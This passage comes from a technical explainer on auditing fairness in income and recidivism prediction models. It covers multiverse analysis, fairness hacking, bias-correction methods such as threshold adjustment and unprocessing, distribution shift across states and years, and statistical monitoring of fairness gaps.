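This conclusion depends on the measure of error. For logistic regression on COMPAS, false positives as a share of everyone in each group differ by 2.1 percentage points between White and non-White defendants, or 3.0 points with abstention. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the single model wrongly flagged about 29% of non-White and 21% of White people. With abstention, the rates were about 22% and 13%, a nine-point gap that few auditors would call close to fair.

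The Californian income task supports the claim better, at least for sex. A single random forest identified about 73% of high earners among both women and men. But its demographic parity gap was 7.4 points, and abstention raised this to 10.3. The study compared only White with non-White people, so gaps between smaller racial groups could be larger.

The experiments more strongly support the narrower conclusion that one trained model is a poor basis for judging a learning method. Cooper's team found that error rates by group could differ radically between models. The team therefore doubts earlier studies that compared a handful of models and claimed that a correction had reduced unfairness. An auditor of a deployed model still has to measure that model, because its predictions are the ones people receive. Someone choosing a training method should train many models with it and report the range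 of gaps between groups as well as the average.

### Thousands of reasonable-looking analyses

Even with a very large sample and a stable model, the analyst has to decide how to clean the data, encode the features, split the rows, set the decision threshold and define the groups. In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, the analyst lists options for these decisions, runs every combination and reports all the results.

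Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to American Community Survey data. Their task was not income but whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes used as inputs | 4 | Both race and sex; neither |
| Racial groups kept in the training data | 5 | All; only the two largest |
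| Scaling of numbers | 2 | Yes; no |
| Form of age | 4 | Exact years; ten-year bands |
| Form of income | 4 | Exact amount; $10,000 bands |
| Encoding of ordered categories | 2 | One-hot; a single number |
| Type of model | 4 | Logistic regression; random forest |
| Split into training and test data | 4 | Fully random; same share of each race in both parts |
| Decision threshold | 3 | A score of 0.5; a fixed share of people |

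The options give 61,440 combinations, and the team trained and tested a model for each. It scored each model's fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true or false positive rates. A score of 0 means equal error rates across groups, and 1 is the worst possible score. The models' scores spanned the full range.

Performance and fairness were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.19 depending on the performance measure. Many models with similar performance had very different fairness scores, so a developer may be able to choose a fairer model without losing much performance. However, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone gets a perfect fairness score of 0 and is useless, and the weakest models in the experiment correctly identified nobody with public insurance.

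The choice of how to split the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores, its interaction with the decision threshold for 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. No other decision or combination of decisions reached 1%. Few analysts would expect the split to matter more for fairness than the type of model. Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same ranking would hold for other tasks.

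### One model, 28 evaluations

The team also varied the evaluation while keeping each model and its predictions fixed. It compared either the majority with everyone else or all racial groups with each other. It kept or removed small groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model and about 1.7 million scores in total.

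For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores across evaluations differed by at least 0.9. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, scored 0.64 in a comparison of all groups on the full test data, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

Tiny groups probably explain much of this range. Dropping the smallest racial group removed only 0.01% of the training data. In a Californian file of 138,554 people, the size Cooper's team gives for this task, that would be about 14 people, with only a handful in the test data. Suppose two of those in the test data have public insurance and the model identifies 60% of such people in the long run. Its measured true positive rate for the group will be 0% or 100% about half the time, and a measure based on the largest difference between any two groups can then approach 1 by chance.

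The range of scores therefore overstates how much the model's treatment of people could differ. The range is also wide because it includes options the team strongly discourages, such as removing small groups from the test data. A multiverse limited to defensible options, with a minimum number of people per group, would probably give a narrower range. The results are still a serious warning about published scores, because papers do use the options the team criticises.

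### How a favourable score gets picked

Suppose a company's model has a real gap between groups, and each evaluation has a 5% chance of missing it. If the company runs 28 independent evaluations, the chance that at least one misses the gap is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Real evaluations share most of their data, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. The company can then publish an evaluation that missed the gap without misreporting any numbers.

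Simson's team calls this "fairness hacking", after "p-hacking", the practice of repeating a statistical analysis in different ways until a result becomes significant. It can happen without bad intentions. An analyst who sees an alarming gap may look for a mistake, find a questionable group or cleaning step, and change it, but might never have looked if the first gap had been small.

A plan fixed in advance prevents this by removing the choice after the results are known. For an income model, the auditor might write down before seeing any test predictions that:

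- the test data are a random 20% of the 2018 Californian rows, selected with a recorded random seed;
- the main measure is the gap in true positive rates at a decision threshold of 0.5;
- Hispanic people form a separate group, and groups with fewer than 100 high earners appear in the tables but not in the headline gap;
- the report will give a 95% bootstrap interval and the range over 101 retrained models.

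The auditor should deposit the plan in a repository that gives it a date nobody can alter. If the plan later has to change, for example because a column contains errors, the report should give the results under both the original and the revised plan.

A company can write a lenient analysis plan in advance, for instance by choosing to compare only White and non-White people. Anyone who writes a plan for UCI Adult today may also already know which choices give small gaps, because the dataset has been public since 1996. It is safer to use data that nobody on the team has analysed.

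Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of multiverse results, which addresses the first weakness because readers can see what a different grouping would have shown. They also warn against using the method to find the best score. Running all 28 evaluations takes little computation because it requires no retraining. Testing design decisions takes more, but a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly.

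When developers use such results to choose a fairer model, the best of thousands of scores is usually partly luck, so the chosen model will tend to look worse on new people. Developers should therefore set aside a third split of the data at the start, use it once to test the chosen model, and publish the result whatever it is.

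## Reducing a disparity and auditing the changed model

A developer can narrow a gap between groups by choosing the fairest of many trained models. They can also reduce the gap directly by changing the training data, the training process, or the decisions based on a finished model's scores.

### Changing the data

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person as a mixture of a few "prototypes", which are invented typical people. A University of Toronto (2019) lecture lists three goals for such a description. It should keep most of the information about the person, hide the protected attribute, and still allow accurate predictions. The method works as follows:

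1. Place a fixed number of prototypes among the real records.
2. Measure the distance *d* from each person to each prototype, and calculate the person's share of prototype *k* as e^(−*d*ₖ) divided by the sum of e^(−*d*) over all prototypes.
3. Rebuild the person's record as the average of the prototypes, weighted by these shares, and predict income from the prototypes' own scores in the same way.
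4. Move the prototypes to reduce three penalties: for rebuilt records that differ from the originals, for wrong income predictions, and for differences between groups in their average share of each prototype.

Someone at a distance of 0.5 from one prototype and 1.5 from another has a weight of 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If the prototypes have income scores of 0.8 and 0.2, this person's score is the weighted average, 0.64.

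Park explains in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the approach is appealing because a trusted body could convert the data once, and vendors could then use it however they liked. But equal average shares guarantee only equal average scores. Suppose every woman scores 0.45, while half of the men score 0.2 and the other half 0.7. Both sexes average 0.45, yet with a decision threshold of 0.5, the model predicts high income for half of the men and none of the women.

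The developer also has to choose a weight for each penalty. For their rebuilt 1994 data, Ding and colleagues searched for good weights and chose 0.0001 for reconstructing the records, 1 for predicting income and 1,000 for parity.

### Changing the training

The simplest way to change the training is to add a multiple of the gap to the penalty that the model minimises. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead turn the fairness requirement into weights on the training rows, so that developers can keep using any learning algorithm that accepts weights. For demographic parity between men and women, the steps are:

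1. Train an ordinary model and compare each group's share of high predictions with the overall share.
2. If the men's share is too high, add a charge to every high prediction for a man and give a discount on every high prediction for a woman.
3. Convert the charges and discounts into row weights and train another model.
4. Adjust the charges according to the remaining gap and repeat, until neither a new model nor new charges would make more than a small difference.
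5. For each future prediction, pick one of the trained models at random.

With a charge and a discount of 0.2, and a cost of 1 for an ordinary mistake, the next round looks like this:

| Person | Cost of predicting high | Cost of predicting low | Label and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning man | 0.2 | 1 | High, 0.8 |
| Low-earning man | 1.2 | 0 | Low, 1.2 |
| High-earning woman | −0.2 | 1 | High, 1.2 |
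| Low-earning woman | 0.8 | 0 | Low, 0.8 |

Each example's weight is the difference between the costs of the two predictions, and its label is the prediction with the lower cost. Missing a high-earning woman now counts 50% more than missing a high-earning man. If the discount exceeded 1, predicting high income would have the lower cost even for low-earning women, and the algorithm would by design train on the wrong label for them.

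The method needs each person's group only during training. It can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, but not calibration or equal precision. Those last two are measured among the people who receive a given score or prediction, and that set of people depends on the model.

### Changing the decisions

Threshold adjustment leaves the model alone. Here is an invented example with 100 men and 100 women, with the number of high earners in brackets:

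| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 (18) | 10 (9) |
| 0.7 | 20 (14) | 10 (7) |
| 0.4 | 20 (8) | 20 (8) |
| 0.1 | 40 (4) | 60 (6) |

With a decision threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model predicts high income for 40 men and 20 women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.3 would close this gap, and so would raising the men's to 0.8:

| | One threshold | Women's lowered | Men's raised |
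|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted high | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Women predicted high | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 77% |
| TPR, men | 73% | 73% | 41% |
| TPR, women | 53% | 80% | 53% |
| FPR, men | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| FPR, women | 6% | 23% | 6% |

Lowering the women's threshold gives 20 more women a high prediction, of whom 8 are high earners and 12 are not. If a high prediction qualifies someone for a loan, the 8 get credit they should have had, and the 12 get loans they may be unable to repay. If a high prediction ends a benefit, the 12 wrongly lose support. Raising the men's threshold leaves the women's predictions unchanged and takes the high prediction away from 20 men, 14 of whom are high earners. Both options reduce the demographic parity gap to zero, so an auditor who sees only the gap cannot tell which one was used.

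Lowering the women's threshold reduces accuracy less than raising the men's because the scores of the women affected are closer to 0.5. Switching a woman with a score of 0.4 to a high-income prediction adds 0.2 mistakes on average, while switching a man with a score of 0.7 to a low-income prediction adds 0.4.

Equal opportunity would require fewer changes. To match the men's true positive rate of 73%, the lender would have to approve about 15 of the 20 women with a score of 0.4. It would have to choose them by lottery, but only because the scores in this example are coarse. Hardt and colleagues show that with continuous scores, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

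Equalised odds is more demanding because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups. Once the women's true positive rate reaches 73%, their false positive rate is 18%, against 14% for men. Moving a threshold changes both rates together, so a single threshold per group usually cannot match them. The solution is to give a group two thresholds and predict high income above the upper one, low income below the lower one, and at random in between. The group for which the model works worst limits the combinations of rates that all groups can reach. In the example, raising the men's false positive rate to 18% would satisfy the criterion without helping any woman.

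### Results for the whole country

Ding and colleagues applied two of these methods to ACSIncome, with boosted trees as the underlying model and demographic parity between White and Black people as the goal. They corrected one national model, then trained and corrected a separate model for each state and pooled the results:

| | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
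|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The national threshold adjustment removed almost the whole gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Fair representations lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and removed hardly any of the gap. This poor result depends on the method's settings. Later experiments with many more settings produced much fairer models, but they were also much less accurate.

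Whether the smaller gap justifies losing 2.5 points of accuracy depends on how much the decision-maker cares about the gap. Kher and colleagues rate a model by its accuracy minus *λ* times its gap, leaving aside the cost of using it, and describe *λ* as a policy preference that cannot be derived from data. With Ding's national figures, the adjusted model scores higher if *λ* is above 2.5 / 17.4, or 0.14. Anyone willing to give up at least a seventh of a point of accuracy to remove one point of the gap should therefore prefer it. The fair representations score below threshold adjustment at any value of *λ*, because they had lower accuracy and a larger gap.

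### One correction or fifty

Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both versions. The state-by-state version was about a point more accurate after adjustment because its models were more accurate to begin with.

The slightly negative gap means that, across the country, the adjusted state models predicted high income a little more often for Black people than for White people. This can happen even with exact parity in every state. Suppose the model predicts high income for 50% of both groups in one state and 30% of both in another. If White people are evenly split between the two states and 60% of Black people live in the first, the national rates are 40% for White people and 42% for Black people. Similarly, a national correction can leave a large gap within a particular state.

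The effect of a correction also varied between states. Fair representations narrowed the gap by about 10 points in some and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others, no doubt partly because some states had a wider gap to close. A national average is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a local lender or agency would lose, and a correction fitted in one state may fail in another.

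Ding and colleagues found little guidance for developers on whether to correct disparities nationally or locally. The choice is easy for a bank that lends in one state, but a federal agency that set thresholds by state would treat two people with the same score and race differently because of where they live, and would need to justify that.

### Testing twenty methods on equal terms

Ding's team conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on their datasets, although hundreds of papers claimed improvements on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argued that many of those comparisons were unfair for two reasons. The competing methods often started from different models, so a better result could reflect a better starting model. Those methods were also allowed to leave some disparity between groups, while researchers usually applied threshold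 adjustment until the disparity was exactly zero, which reduces accuracy the most.

"Unprocessing" solves the first problem by undoing a fairness correction. It takes a model trained with a fairness constraint and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 30 points, while a fairness-trained model B has 78% and 5 points. Neither model is better on both accuracy and fairness. If unprocessing brings B to 80% and 28 points, then A has the better scores, and adjusting A's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points should give an accuracy above B's original 78%.

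For the second problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, permitting a gap of just five points made coin tosses unnecessary.

They then compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary models: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with five fairness methods, including fair representations and two versions of the method by Agarwal and colleagues. For each dataset, the experiment ran as follows:

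1. Train each of the 20 methods 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gives 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all of them on separate validation data and select the most accurate.
3. Adjust the thresholds of this one model for every permitted gap from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the adjusted versions with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The gap was the largest difference between any two racial groups in either true or false positive rates. Cruz and Hardt ran the experiment on ACSIncome and the four other folktables tasks, once with four racial groups and once with only White and Black people. Including a further test on a health survey, the experiments covered 11,000 models.

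In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Fair representations and the other method that changes the data did worst. The best of the other methods changed the training process, but the main version of Agarwal's method took about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees. Calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model's scores were available.

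Plain boosted trees were the most accurate model for ACSIncome, but in the main experiments on three other tasks, the most accurate model combined boosted trees with a fairness method. Some fairness methods therefore produced better scores, perhaps because they used more computing time. A developer could try them to get better scores and still make the final correction with thresholds.

The gap also depended on how many racial groups were compared. Before any correction, the most accurate ACSIncome model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 points with two, so a method tested only on White and Black people has a much smaller gap to close.

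### Why adjusting the best model works

A theorem by Hardt and colleagues gives the result a theoretical basis. If a model gives each person's exact probability of high income, based on all the features and the person's group, then the most accurate predictions that satisfy equalised odds or equal opportunity can be derived from that probability and the group alone.

Adjusting the scores by group can do at least as well as any other method of making fair predictions. The proof starts with any fair set of predictions and replaces each person's prediction with that of a randomly chosen person from the same group with the same probability of high income. Once that probability is known, the other features provide no more information about income, so the swap doesn't change any group's error rates or the overall accuracy. The new predictions depend only on the probability and the group, so adjusting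 the scores can produce them.

Real scores only estimate the exact probabilities, and a second theorem bounds how much this can raise the adjusted model's error rate. The bound depends on *D*, the largest difference, across all groups, true labels and thresholds, between the share of people whose model score is above the threshold and the share whose exact probability is. The adjusted model's error rate is at most 2√2 × *D* above the best possible. When *D* is two percentage points, the limit is 5.7 points, more than twice the accuracy that Ding's team lost in reaching parity. The bound is too loose to establish which method is best in practice, so that judgment rests mostly on the experiments.

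### Where the result stops

Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data, where boosted trees probably come close to the exact probabilities. Their findings may not hold for images and text, and researchers have constructed cases in which threshold adjustment is not the best method. Cruz and Hardt's findings may also not hold for small datasets, because the health survey, with 49,075 rows, gave much less certain results than the census tasks.

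The experiments measured only differences in error rates. The theorem covers any criterion that depends only on predictions, true labels and groups, such as demographic parity. It does not cover individual fairness or causal criteria, because these depend on people's other features.

Threshold adjustment also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Many US lenders cannot collect an applicant's race or sex, so they may be unable to use this method, even though it performed best in the comparison. Agarwal's method can produce a model that works without this information, which gives these lenders a reason to use it even if it takes longer and is somewhat less accurate.

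In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a training penalty that compares the whole distribution of scores between groups, and they report better results than with earlier penalties. A developer choosing a method would learn more from a comparison with a well-adjusted ordinary model than from a comparison with earlier penalties.

### False positives and the law

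Besse and colleagues lowered the threshold for women on UCI Adult and kept the men's at 0.5 to reach a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 between women and men. Overall accuracy fell only a little, but false positives among women clearly increased, and their account implies that more than half of the women predicted to have high incomes did not have them.

The base rates make frequent false positives among women almost unavoidable. If a model predicts high income for 26% of men, a ratio of 0.8 requires the same prediction for about 21% of women. Only 11% of women in the dataset are high earners, so even a model that identified all of them would be wrong about nearly half of the women it selected. Overall accuracy hides the problem because women make up only a third of the dataset.

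Besse's team also trained separate models for men and women, which avoids choosing a threshold by hand. The ratio improved for every type of model, but only to about the level already in the data.

The team called using different thresholds "positive discrimination" and warned that it may count as legally unfair. The risk is greatest in US hiring, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. A company should take legal advice before using group thresholds, even if they perform well on census data.

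### Stopping short of full parity

A developer can also narrow a gap without closing it. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) studied models that predict income itself instead of a yes-or-no label. Their method finds each person's rank within their group and moves the groups' predictions at that rank closer together.

Suppose the larger of two groups makes up 60% of the data. At a given rank, the model predicts $49,000 for the larger group and $40,100 for the smaller one. Halving the gap on the logarithmic scale the team used would change these predictions to about $47,100 and $42,600. The smaller group's prediction moves further because the method keeps the weighted average fixed. In a simulation with three groups, the predictions for the smallest group moved almost three times as far as those for the largest.

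On 2018 data for 207,019 Californians, the method had an *R*² (the share of the variation in income that the model explains) of 0.582 without correction. Full parity between White and non-White people lowered *R*² by 0.008. Halving the gap instead of closing it avoided about 61% of this loss. Closing the last part of a gap lowers *R*² the most because squared errors grow faster than the adjustment. Moving a prediction twice as far from its best value adds four times as much squared error.

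When White, Black and Asian people were treated as separate groups, the largest gap was always between Black and Asian people. An auditor who compared each group only with White people, who made up about three-quarters of the sample, would have missed this gap.

These figures come from a single split of the data, and the method needs each person's race to make a prediction. The small loss in *R*² is also hard to compare with a loss of accuracy on a yes-or-no label, where a slight change in the prediction can move someone across the threshold.

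### A model pretrained for fairness

Kenfack and colleagues tried to build fairness into a type of pretrained network that labels new tables without further training. They pretrained the network on artificial tables, removing a randomly chosen feature from each and treating it as the protected attribute. One part of the network learned to predict the label and another to predict the protected attribute. A "gradient reversal layer" flipped the sign of the second part's learning signal before it reached the shared part of the network, so the shared part learned to discard information that revealed the attribute.

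To use the finished model, a bank supplies labelled examples that include each person's sex, but it does not need the new client's sex. This would help a bank that knows the sex of people in a research sample but cannot ask applicants for theirs, though someone still has to collect that sample.

Across 120 ACS tasks, versions of the model reduced unfairness by 32–75% compared with the strongest ordinary pretrained network, with 2–11% lower accuracy. The strongest setting also made the protected attribute hard to predict. In Alabama's ACSIncome data, a separate model predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.78 from the original features, but only 0.54, close to chance, from the network's internal representation.

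The team also compared the model with Agarwal's method on the Alabama data. The new model did as well or better on error-rate gaps between men and women, but Agarwal's method did better on the gaps between age groups. The main comparisons did not include threshold adjustment, so they do not overturn Cruz and Hardt's result. The results do suggest that developers who lack the attribute at prediction time now have a faster alternative to retraining for every new task.

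### What to measure again

A correction produces a new set of decisions, and the earlier audit no longer describes them. The auditor should repeat at least these checks:

| Measure again | Reason |
|---|---|
| The corrected gap, on people who played no part in the correction | In Wang's three-group test, exact parity on the data used for fitting still left 29% of the largest gap in new data |
| Both error rates and precision in every group | Lowering the women's threshold in the invented example cut their precision from 80% to 60% |
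| The number of people whose prediction changed, by group and true label | A zero gap can come from helping one group or from harming the other |
| Calibration within groups, if anyone still sees the scores | Adjusting thresholds leaves the scores as they were, but retraining changes them |
| Gaps for other protected attributes and for combinations of them | A correction for race can widen a gap by sex, or leave Black women worse off |
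| Repeated predictions for the same person | Random choices between models or thresholds can give one applicant two different answers |
| Results at other income cut-offs | A correction that looks cheap at $50,000 can cost much more accuracy near the median |

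## Auditing a model in a new place or a later year

An income model that passes an audit in California may fail one in Texas, or in California five years later. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the people in the training data and the people the model is later used on. Auditors can test for this problem in advance with census microdata, which include people's incomes and support the same prediction task in every state and across many years.

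### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on a single state's ACSIncome records and tested them in all 50 states. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap by race both varied substantially, and either could rise or fall outside the training state. They then adjusted the decision thresholds to reach parity in the training state, but the same thresholds could leave a gap elsewhere. The thresholds equalise the groups only for the training state's scores, and a state with different jobs and schooling produces different scores.

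Some of the variation between states is due to chance. In the 2019 income data, *Context matters for fairness* (2022) counted 20 Black people in Montana (0.36% of the state's sample), far too few to estimate a true positive rate reliably.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) compared places by how much each feature contributed to the predictions of an income model trained on California's 2014 data. California's 2018 data was the closest match to the 2014 data. Kansas's 2018 data was the easiest to tell apart from it, and place of birth was one of the main reasons.

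### From one year to the next

Ding's team also trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. The same was true of corrected models, so one that reached parity in 2014 still had it in 2018.

Disparities in actual incomes can change over time. Le Quy and colleagues plotted Californian incomes from 2007 to 2019 and found that the gap between men's and women's incomes grew.

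Ding's test also ends before the pandemic, the wage growth that followed and the 2020 changes to race coding. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* reaches 2024, but for employment rather than income. It compares a model trained on 2013 data with a version retrained at fixed intervals, over ten survey years in 29 states. The false positive rate here is the share of people not at work whom the model predicts to be at work:

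| Average effect of retraining | Each record counts once | With survey weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and White people | −0.7 points | +0.5 points |
| False positive rate for Black people | +0.6 points | +1.1 points |

Retraining therefore narrowed or widened the gap depending on the weights, and Black people's false positive rate was worse either way. These averages cover all ten years, so they don't isolate the effect of the pandemic. To get an answer for income, an auditor can repeat Ding's test on the later microdata, after allowing for the new race coding and for wage growth, which has made the $50,000 cut-off easier to pass.

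### Why gaps move

A gap can change because the mix of people is different, or because the same features now go with different incomes. Researchers call the first an X-shift and the second a Y|X-shift, where X is the features and Y is the label.

Here is an invented model that predicts high income for everyone with a degree and low income for everyone else. At home, 40% of men and 40% of women have degrees. In both groups, 70% of graduates and 20% of other people are high earners. Now suppose a lender takes the model to a state where fewer women have degrees, or to one where degrees pay women less. Nothing changes for men:

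| | At home | Fewer women have degrees | Degrees pay women less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| High earners among women graduates | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| Precision for women | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy for women | 76% | 77% | 68% |

In the state with fewer women graduates, both gaps widen while accuracy rises slightly, so a lender that tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. In the state where degrees pay women less, the demographic parity gap stays at zero because the model makes the same predictions as in its home state, and the problem can be detected only by comparing those predictions with true incomes.

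If nobody changes a model, its demographic parity gap can change only when people's features change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) measured changes within states between 2014 and 2018 and found a shift of about 0.1 in the label but less than 0.01 in every other variable. This probably explains much of the stability that Ding's team found. If the features hardly change while the share of high earners does, the relation between them must have changed. That would lower accuracy without changing the demographic parity gap, so a steady gap is weak evidence that error rates held steady.

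Disparity can change even when a model's output does not. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied a property valuation system in Chicago and its suburbs, where assessed values stay fixed between reassessments while house prices keep changing. In the south suburbs, the study's measure of disparity improved by nearly a fifth between one reassessment and the next. An audit would have found a large fairness gain from the algorithm in Chicago in 2021 and none in the suburbs over the next two years.

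The paper argues that relative price movements are enough to predict the direction of such a drift. Something similar should hold for income. If pay rises fastest in jobs held mostly by women, an old model will increasingly miss high-earning women.

### Which kind of shift dominates

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), built a benchmark called WhyShift from five datasets, including ACSIncome. To separate the two kinds of shift, they reweighted the records from both places to give the same mix of people. A person with features *x* gets a weight that makes the shared mix proportional to:

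*p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

Here *p* and *q* are the frequencies of those features in the old and new places, so the shared mix consists mostly of people whose features are reasonably common in both. Any loss of accuracy that remains in this mix must come from a change in how features relate to income.

The paper examines 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of them, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for over half of the loss. The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The pairs cover several tasks and all involve large losses, so they do not show that most small losses have the same cause.

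Moving an income model from California to Puerto Rico cost 10.3 points of accuracy, 89% of it from a changed relation. The WhyShift team looked for the people most affected:

1. Train a model to guess whether each person lives in California or Puerto Rico, and use its guesses to calculate the weights.
2. Train one income model for each place on the weighted records.
3. Fit a small decision tree that finds where the two income models disagree most.

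For boosted trees, the tree identified women graduates aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The team suspected that language mattered in these jobs, since Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. ACSIncome has no column for English proficiency, but the full survey does. Adding that column reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a feature that is missing in one place may be irrelevant in another.

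Collecting new records also helped. Adding records for 250 Puerto Ricans from the affected group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 at random. A developer who does this should also check the error rates of the other groups, because the experiment measured only accuracy.

Changing the algorithm made much less difference. The fairness methods in the benchmark performed about as well as ordinary boosted trees after a shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to 172 pairs and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025). Changes in the relation between features and outcome again dominated, and methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports more success with features from a language model, across 7,650 transfers between states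 on three ACS tasks. It also warns that the old data may be of little use for learning about the new place, which is a good reason to collect at least some labelled records there.

The time-based shifts in WhyShift show the opposite pattern. For a model that predicts public health insurance in New York, accuracy fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and a change in how the features relate to the outcome explained only 13% of the loss. Income prediction may differ, because the label's dollar cut-off stays fixed while wages rise.

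### What to log, and what has to wait

A company that uses an income model should log each person's inputs, score and decision, with the date, the place, the model version and the decision threshold. It also needs each person's protected attributes, where the law allows it to hold them, and their true income, with the date it became known. Without the version and threshold, an auditor cannot tell a change in the population from a change in the software.

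Some metrics need only the predictions, while others have to wait for true incomes:

| Metric | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap and disparate impact ratio | Decisions and groups | At once |
| Mix of features and scores in each group | Inputs, scores and groups | At once |
| Precision | True incomes of people with a high prediction | When those incomes arrive |
| True and false positive rates, calibration | True incomes of people with high and low predictions | When those incomes arrive, if the company checks both kinds of people |

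Kher and colleagues account for this delay in their method for choosing between models as cases come in. The method updates the estimated parity gap after every prediction, but it can update an estimate based on equal opportunity or equalised odds only once the label is available.

Waiting for labels does not help if they are never collected. A lender that verifies income only for people with a high prediction cannot calculate a true positive rate. The simplest solution is to verify income for a random sample of everyone, whatever the model predicted.

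### Simple monitors and their false alarms

The fairness packages AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at a single point in time. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias metrics on a schedule and sends an alert if a confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

That paper proposes a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which can catch a small but persistent excess. In each period, if the demographic parity gap is above 0.11, the monitor adds the excess to a running total. It raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 each time, so the alert comes in the fourth period. The test used eight evaluations, one of them on ACS income data, but it simulated the drift by moving the gap 60% of the way back to its level before correction.

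The rule doesn't adjust for sample size. Suppose a model predicts high income for exactly half of each group in the long run, and each week brings 25 people from a small group and 100 from a large one. By chance alone, the measured gap will exceed 0.21 in about 6% of weeks, and one such week triggers an alert. A false alarm is very likely over 30 weeks.

Ordinary significance tests account for sample size, but repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests a fair model at the 5% level on a new batch of people every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing less often reduces false alarms but leaves a real problem undetected for longer.

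A company could make each test stricter than the last, for instance by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on the first test and halving it each time. The allowed chances would then never add up to more than 5%. By the twelfth test, however, the allowed chance would be about 0.001%, and the monitor would miss all but the most extreme changes.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that an auditor can check after every observation. It imagines a gambler who bets that the model is unfair. To compare true positive rates for men and women at the 5% level, the auditor proceeds as follows:

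1. Give the gambler imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Choose a stake *λ* between −½ and ½, using only the results of earlier rounds. A positive stake is a bet that the model identifies more high-earning men than women.
3. Take the next high-earning man and the next high-earning woman. Let *d* be 1 if only the man has a high prediction, −1 if only the woman has one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + *λd*.
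5. Stop and conclude that the rates differ if the wealth reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With a stake of 0.2, each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2, 0.8 or 1. If the model is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so expected wealth stays at 1. No more than 5% of gamblers can then ever reach 20. If more did, and each stopped there, the average wealth of all the gamblers would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit therefore applies to the whole audit, however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the audit ends.

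Now suppose the model identifies 70% of high-earning men and 50% of high-earning women. The gambler wins 35% of rounds and loses 15%, and at a stake of 0.2 the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 100 rounds. The actual method adjusts the stake based on the results so far. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect, because the expected number of rounds grows roughly with 1 / gap². A lender that verifies the incomes of ten high earners a month in its smaller group would need about ten months to detect this 20-point gap, and more than three years to detect a 10-point gap.

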